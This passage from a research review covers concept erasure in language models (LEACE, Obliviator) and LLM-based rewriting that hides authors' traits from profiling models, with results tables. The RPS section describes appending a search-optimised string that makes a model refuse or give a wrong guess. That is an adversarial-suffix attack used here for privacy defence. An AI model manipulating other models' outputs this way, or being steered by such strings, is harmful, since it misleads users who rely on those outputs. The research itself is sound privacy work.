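*LEACE* also reports an experiment that comes closer to testing understanding. The experiment removed linearly readable information about part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer of several language models, rather than only from a final representation. It measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

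| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed | Predicting from word frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the damage came from losing part-of-speech information, not from removing directions in general. Pythia 12B ended up worse than a predictor that uses only word frequencies.

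The damage also depended on the erasure method. SAL, an older method, raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24, nearly twice the level with LEACE, because it also damaged other information. Nullspace projection would have been worse still. In a test on a single layer of BERT, it removed 360 of 768 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left some part-of-speech information behind, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Someone who saw only results from the cruder methods would overestimate how much a model depends on the erased property.

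Part of speech is not an author trait, and readers need to tell nouns from verbs to understand a text. The experiment still shows how to measure what a model loses when researchers remove information it relies on. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts, and dialect would be a good candidate.

### Obliviator

*LEACE* conjectured that protecting a trait against every possible classifier would damage the representation, unless one knew in detail how the data were generated. Later papers still tried. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) looked for an edit that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) aimed to make the representation fully independent of the trait.

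Obliviator is based on a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. In the example with 0, 3 and −1, the number itself has the same average for both groups, but its square averages 0 for American texts and 3 for British ones. The square is therefore correlated with origin even though the number isn't. HSIC covers a very large family of such functions at once:

HSIC = Σ σᵢ²

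Each σ measures how strongly some function of the representation varies with some function of the trait. With a suitable family of functions, the total is zero only if the representation and the trait are independent.

The method repeats two steps. First, it trains a small network to produce a new representation that has low HSIC with the trait and high HSIC with the original representation, and also with the task labels if they are available. Then it searches for functions of the new representation that are uncorrelated with the trait and preserve as much of the wanted information as possible. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

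Akbari and colleagues tested this on the biographies and on two sets of dialect tweets, one for sentiment and one for mention detection. They measured leakage with ten classifiers and reported the result from the most accurate one. Using more than one kind of classifier mattered because, on a simplified version of their method, neural-network probes did no better than chance while another kind recovered the trait about 80% of the time.

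With BERT, Obliviator brought leakage close to chance on all three datasets. The best of the rival methods, which included nullspace projection and the Adversarial Scrubber, left the trait this many percentage points above chance:

| Task and trait | BERT trained on the task, labels available to the eraser | Unmodified BERT, no task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mention, race | 12 | 12 |
| Sentiment, race | 13 | 9 |
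| Profession, gender | 14 | 8 |

The last traces of gender information took the longest to remove. On biographies, with a BERT model trained on the task and an eraser given no labels, the accuracy of predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 70% in 38 seconds. Reducing it from 63% to chance took 70 minutes.

When the eraser could use task labels, it removed race from the dialect tweets with little loss in sentiment or mention detection. The loss was more noticeable without labels, which identify the information to protect. Without them, the eraser has to treat sentiment like anything else a tweet contains.

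### Why the cost varied

Akbari and colleagues also removed gender from the representations of the biographies in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek LLM 7B. GPT-2 lost about as much accuracy on professions as BERT did. Llama and DeepSeek lost less, and with task labels DeepSeek lost only a little. They concluded that the loss reflects associations a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real-world link between the trait and the task.

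All four models processed biographies from the same collection, so if erasing gender does little damage in one model, the texts can't have forced the greater damage in another. However, DeepSeek's representations contain 4,096 numbers and BERT's 768, so the difference could be due to the size of the representations as much as to how capable the models are.

A newer method from Simai and colleagues has since reduced the loss of other information further. It keeps whatever it needs to reconstruct the original representation once given the trait, and it used no profession labels. They compared it with Obliviator on the same biographies, where always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

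| Model | Accuracy for gender after erasure | Accuracy for profession, Simai and colleagues | Accuracy for profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The ranges cover Obliviator with and without task labels. At nearly the same leakage, BERT kept at least 13 more points of accuracy with Obliviator, so much of the accuracy loss in earlier experiments came from the particular erasure method used rather than from erasure itself. The advantage of more capable models is less clear here. Obliviator's lowest score for DeepSeek is below its lowest score for BERT, and the figure for Llama overstates its advantage because more of the trait remained.

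Removing a trait did more harm when the data was skewed. Akbari and colleagues built versions of the sentiment dataset in which tweets in African American English made up 50% to 80% of the happy tweets and a correspondingly smaller share of the sad ones. Without using sentiment labels, they erased race from the representations of DeepMoji, an older network trained to predict emojis.

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | After reducing accuracy for race to 55% |
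|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

With balanced data, removing nearly all the evidence of dialect lowered accuracy by less than a point. At 80% skew, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points. Theory predicts some loss when the right answers differ between groups, but Zhao and Gordon's bound would allow 70% accuracy at that skew even if the representations contained no information about dialect. Akbari and colleagues attribute the extra loss to the sample, which gives the eraser a misleading estimate of how dialect and sentiment are related. Collections of real text are rarely balanced, so an eraser trained on them could remove information about what people said as well as who they were.

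### What the tests leave out

The race labels in these experiments are crude. A statistical method assigned them using each author's location and the words in the tweet, so they reflect dialect more than race. This is a serious flaw in a study of racial bias, but it makes the tweets more relevant here, because dialect is the trait whose inference is most plausibly inseparable from understanding language. The biographies are less relevant than they seem, because their gender labels describe the subject, who may not be the author.

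The simplicity of the tasks is a bigger limitation. Judging whether a tweet is happy or sad requires one bit of information, and an eraser with access to the labels could in principle keep that bit and discard the rest of the message. Obliviator came close to this in one of Akbari and colleagues' examples, where at an intermediate stage it had reduced BERT's 768 numbers to three. A classifier could still identify the person's profession about 85% of the time, but probably no one could tell from those three numbers where the person had studied or what they had won a prize for.

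Most of the experiments also removed trait information from the representation after the model had processed the text. BERT could have used a writer's dialect to interpret a tweet before Obliviator removed the dialect information. Small losses in task performance therefore support the idea that trait information can be discarded after the model uses it, but they don't show that the model could have interpreted the text without it.

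Song and Shmatikov tested whether it matters at which layer a trait is removed, using images of faces rather than text. Removing identity at the first layer of a network that recognised gender lowered its accuracy by 45 points at the strongest setting, whereas removing it at the last layer lowered accuracy by less than one point. With gentler censoring, the drop from removal at the first layer was under two points.

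Simai and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B as it generated text. Steering the model away from toxic language cut its average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81. The experiment did not test erasing author traits. Toxicity is a property of the text rather than its author, and the researchers kept the model's original state and added a correction to it, because replacing the state at every word would have let small reconstruction errors build up. Any information about a user's traits in the original state could therefore have remained.

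### Erasing dialect while a model reads

None of these experiments removed information about an author's dialect from a generative model's representations and then tested whether the model still understood what people wrote. A decisive test would do this with a current open-weight model and passages like those proposed earlier. Some passages would contain expressions whose meaning varies by dialect, and others would contain dialect words that have only one meaning. The model would paraphrase each passage, translate it and answer questions about it in its own words, so that an eraser could not pass the test by preserving a single label.

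The researchers would remove dialect from the first layer onwards in one condition, from halfway through in another, and only near the end in a third. They would repeat the erasure at every later layer, in case one of them recovered dialect information that an imperfect eraser had missed. To measure how much remained, they would train new nonlinear probes and test them on writers whose text was not used to fit the eraser. They would also remove random directions that change the representations by the same amount, to show how much damage comes from interference alone.

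If the model still understood the ambiguous passages when erasure began at the first layer, it would not need an estimate of dialect. If early erasure hurt comprehension more than the random control did but late erasure didn't, the model would need the dialect to interpret the text but not afterwards. If even late erasure hurt comprehension, that would suggest that the eraser could not separate the dialect from the meaning.

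Early erasure would be the hardest condition to interpret, because removing every sign that a writer is South African might also remove the meaning of "braai". If the model also failed on passages with only one meaning, its errors on "just now" could come from losing vocabulary rather than from losing its estimate of the writer's dialect.

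## What rewriting text to hide its author costs in meaning

Rewriting a text to hide its author can remove meaning, as erasing traits inside a model can, but anyone can compare the two versions of the text and see what was lost. The rewrite leaves the reader's abilities intact, so any loss of understanding comes from what the new version leaves out.

### Guess, rewrite, repeat

Commercial anonymisers miss clues such as the Melbourne commuter's "hook turn". In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) proposed using a language model's skill at profiling to find them. One model guesses the traits the writer wants to hide and explains its reasoning. Another rewrites the passages behind those guesses, deleting details or making them vaguer. The first model then guesses again from the new version alone, and the process repeats until it can't infer the traits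 or a set number of rounds has passed. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex, and the second removed subtler wording that still revealed it.

Staab and colleagues measured privacy by how often a strong model could still guess a trait. Older tests counted how many revealing phrases the software had removed, which can be misleading. For example, someone who writes that they are 25 and were 9 when the first iPhone came out has revealed their age twice. Deleting one statement would earn half credit on the older tests, but the other would still reveal their age. In tests by Staab and colleagues, three rounds of rewriting lowered the guessing model's accuracy from 66.3% to 45.3%.

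A language model compared the two versions to measure what the text had lost. It rated how readable the new version was, whether it meant the same as the original, and whether it contained anything invented. In a separate study, 50 people preferred the models' rewrites to those of conventional software.

How much meaning a rewrite loses depends on why the author included the clue. One commenter calls the "left shark" hilarious and mentions walking over to see it live after final exams. The shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so a reader can infer that the commenter was there. Deleting the mention of the walk would hide the location and keep the opinion, but if the commenter's point was that they had been there, the rewrite would lose it.

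### Removing only what the writer didn't need to say

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, tried to build that distinction into the rewriting. A model first estimates the writer's purpose, using five broad categories such as expressing oneself, sharing information and asking for help. It then lists the phrases that reveal each trait and sets how precisely the text may reveal that trait, given the purpose. Finally, the method changes as few of those phrases as possible.

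The researchers compared this with other methods on two collections of Reddit-style text. A score of 1 for meaning would indicate no change.

| Method | PersonalReddit: traits guessed | PersonalReddit: meaning | SynthPAI: traits guessed | SynthPAI: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 65.0% | 1 | 60.7% | 1 |
| Commercial masking | 41.1% | 0.787 | 49.9% | 0.727 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 61.4% | 0.937 | 57.9% | 0.854 |
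| Adversarial loop | 36.5% | 0.833 | 33.4% | 0.847 |
| Shen and colleagues | 35.3% | 0.956 | 41.0% | 0.981 |

On PersonalReddit, the new method hid about as much about the author as the adversarial loop did and preserved more of the meaning. On SynthPAI, it also preserved more of the meaning but hid less. Ordinary paraphrasing hid very little on either dataset, because a paraphrase can keep details, such as the name of a park in Oslo, that point to where the author lives.

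These scores for meaning are probably too high. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did the rewriting, the guessing and the judging, so it may have missed the same things at each step. Ten people rated 200 of the texts and gave the method 7.5 out of 10 for preserving meaning and intent, which was still the best score, ahead of 6.7 for the adversarial loop. Shen and colleagues had also removed texts whose purpose was unclear or ambiguous, which probably excluded a lot of irony.

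### Rewriting the clues or stopping the guess

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents two defences. The first, TRACE, refines the adversarial loop by giving the rewriting model the guessing model's step-by-step reasoning and the words that a model weights most heavily when guessing a trait.

When GPT-3.5 both rewrote the texts and guessed the authors' traits, it guessed correctly 67.6% of the time on the original texts, 37.1% after the older loop and 26.9% after TRACE. But TRACE scored lower on a combined measure of how well the rewrites kept the meaning, stayed readable and avoided invented content (80.8 out of 100, against 91.7 for the older loop). When GPT-4o did both jobs, TRACE hid traits no better than the older loop, with guessing accuracy of 26.7% after TRACE and 25.7% after the older loop.

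The averages hide large differences between traits. The figures below are percentages of correct guesses before and after rewriting. The two studies used different texts and guessing models, so only the change within each study is meaningful.

| Trait | Shen and colleagues, PersonalReddit | Yan and colleagues, TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 59.3 → 9.8 | 73.6 → 6.9 |
| Place of birth | 54.9 → 9.9 | 83.8 → 15.0 |
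| Occupation | 57.4 → 20.4 | 51.1 → 17.0 |
| Relationship status | 75.7 → 33.8 | 57.1 → 28.6 |
| Age | 50.0 → 40.0 | 36.4 → 23.6 |
| Gender | 89.0 → 73.2 | 79.3 → 52.8 |
| Income | 73.6 → 74.5 | 51.3 → 41.3 |

Location was the easiest to hide, probably because often only a few nouns reveal it, and a rewriter can replace them with vaguer ones. Clues to income and age are more likely to be spread through everything a person describes doing. The remaining accuracy for gender and income is hard to interpret, though, because a guesser with only a few options will often be right by chance.

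Yan and colleagues' second defence, RPS, keeps the writer's words unchanged and adds a short string of text at the end. A search program adjusts this string until a model asked to profile the author replies with something like "I cannot answer that". This lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 53.7% to 1.7%. If the attacker guessed at random whenever the model refused, accuracy would be about 14%.

With RPS, the writer adds a string to the message to limit what a model discloses. Every clue is still in the text, so a person can infer as much as before, and so can any model that ignores the string. Qwen2.5-7B tended to answer anyway, so it needed a different string that pushed it towards a wrong guess. That could be worse for the writer than no defence if the model then used the false trait in its advice.

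RPS scored about 98% for preserving meaning, but on a different measure. Yan and colleagues used embedding similarity, comparing a small language model's representations of the two versions. The high score is unsurprising because RPS keeps all the original words. It doesn't measure how a person would react to the odd string at the end of a message.

### Lost jokes

These measures may miss some changes of tone. A capable judge model would probably detect a change from sarcasm to sincere praise, because it reverses the message. It is less likely to penalize a rewrite that keeps the facts but loses the joke. Shen and colleagues' instructions cover whether the new version conveys the same message, but include no separate question about tone or irony.

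One of their examples is by an invented 62-year-old engineer in Oslo who describes weekend outings, apparently with his wife. He jokes that the weather is about as predictable as his old laptop restarting successfully. Their method changed "old" to "unreliable", presumably because an old laptop hints at an old owner, but the new word explains the joke. It also changed the brown cheese in his sandwiches to "our favorite cheese", which removed a Norwegian in-joke, though a reader can still follow his advice to try something new together. The adversarial loop damaged that advice more by dropping the word "together". A third method changed "we" to "I" throughout, which turned an idea for couples into an idea for one person.

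Shen and colleagues checked whether the writer's purpose had changed, but their categories are too broad to capture this kind of loss. A joke and a flat statement of the same opinion both count as self-expression. Their human raters also scored how expressive and socially acceptable each version was, which comes closer to measuring tone, but a rewrite can sound natural and still not sound like the original.

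Embedding similarity is even less suitable. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, found it almost useless for recognising journalists by their style because, they explained, it mostly captures a text's topic. They then used it to check that their rewrites of news articles had preserved the meaning. If their explanation is right, this check would be unlikely to detect that a dry, mocking report had become a neutral one.

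*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes a writer's tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length from five samples, then rewrites new texts to suppress them. In one rewrite, a blogger's mention of an article on "human stupidity" became a mention of a piece about "human behavior patterns". This kept roughly the same subject but removed the blogger's opinion of humanity.

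When rewriting removes social meaning, readers understand the text less well only if the author intended to convey that meaning, for example by choosing "stupidity" to be rude.

### Changing the style and keeping the subject

Khan and colleagues tested their system on texts by ten bloggers and nine people who wrote Google reviews. They measured how well a classifier identified the writers using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. A classifier trained on the original texts scored 66 on the blogs before rewriting and 26 afterwards, and its score on the reviews fell from 77 to 21. Retraining the classifier on rewritten reviews, as an attacker could, raised its score on the reviews to 35.

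The rewrites' average embedding similarity to the originals was only about 0.70, where 1 is identical. Rewrites from a different model were closer to the original blogs, at 0.82, but the classifier scored 49 on them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an identification score can fall because rewriting loses content as well as because it hides style.

Zhang and Zhang's rewriting also made authors harder to identify. Their system first tries to identify an article's author, using measurements such as sentence length and the number of different words, and then turns its reasons into instructions for a rewrite. When it judged whether a particular journalist wrote an article, its F1 was 0.83 on the originals, 0.76 after an ordinary paraphrase and 0.56 after a guided rewrite, not far above guessing. When it searched for the author, the right name was among its top three for 15.6% of the originals,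 3.5% of the paraphrases and 1.2% of the guided rewrites. However, the instructions can include replacing specialist terms and changing which themes an article emphasises, which alters what the journalist said.

Rewriting a text is less effective at hiding its author from frontier models. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise their authors' style while preserving the content, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 who had written them. Each figure in the last column is the average for two rewrites.

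| Texts | Authors named, original | Authors named, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41% | 16% |
| Public peer reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 20% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting barely hid who wrote research papers, as we would expect if the subject matter identifies the writer. Opus 5.5 could often name one of a paper's authors from the title and abstract, and a faithful paraphrase has to describe the same research. Rewriting also did little to hide well-known fiction writers. Of 34 stories by people Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the writer for 32 before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

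Citations show why content is hard to disguise. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. A paraphrase that preserves the content will preserve the citation. Deleting the citation would help hide the reviewer, but the paper's authors would no longer know which earlier work they had been told to read.

### An apprentice's question

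None of these studies tested whether a reader could still answer a rewritten question correctly. An invented example shows what the result might be. Someone writes: "Gaffer's only giving us nine quid an hour. I'm 19, second year of my apprenticeship as a sparky in Leeds. Is that legal?"

The answer is no. British employers may pay a lower minimum wage to apprentices who are under 19 or in their first year, but they must pay other apprentices the normal minimum for their age. Nine pounds is above the apprentice minimum but below the minimum for a 19-year-old.

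| Change to the message | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Put it into standard English: "My employer pays me £9 an hour" | Still no |
| Replace "Leeds" with "the UK" | Still no |
| Remove "as a sparky" (an electrician) | Still no |
| Remove the age, or replace it with "a teenager" | Yes if the writer is under 19, otherwise no |
| Remove every sign of the country, including the currency | Depends on the country |

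A tool that hides an author's dialect has to interpret it correctly to preserve the meaning. In northern England, for example, "giving us" can mean "giving me", and a rewriter who missed this might turn a question about one person's pay into one about a whole team's. A rewriter who knew the dialect could change the style of that question without losing any meaning.

The city and the trade can also be removed, because the law on this point doesn't depend on either. Removing the age would change the answer, and a rewriter would need to know the wage rules to see why. If the apprentice were in their first year, the lower rate would apply at any age and deleting "19" would be harmless. So a rewriter can't rely on a fixed list of traits, or on a general purpose such as "asking for help", to decide what is safe to remove.

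An adviser who didn't know the apprentice's age could still explain both cases and let the apprentice work out which one applied. This is a reasonable way to protect someone's privacy when only one fact is missing. If the age, the year of the apprenticeship and the country were all missing, the adviser could offer little more than a general guide to minimum-wage law.
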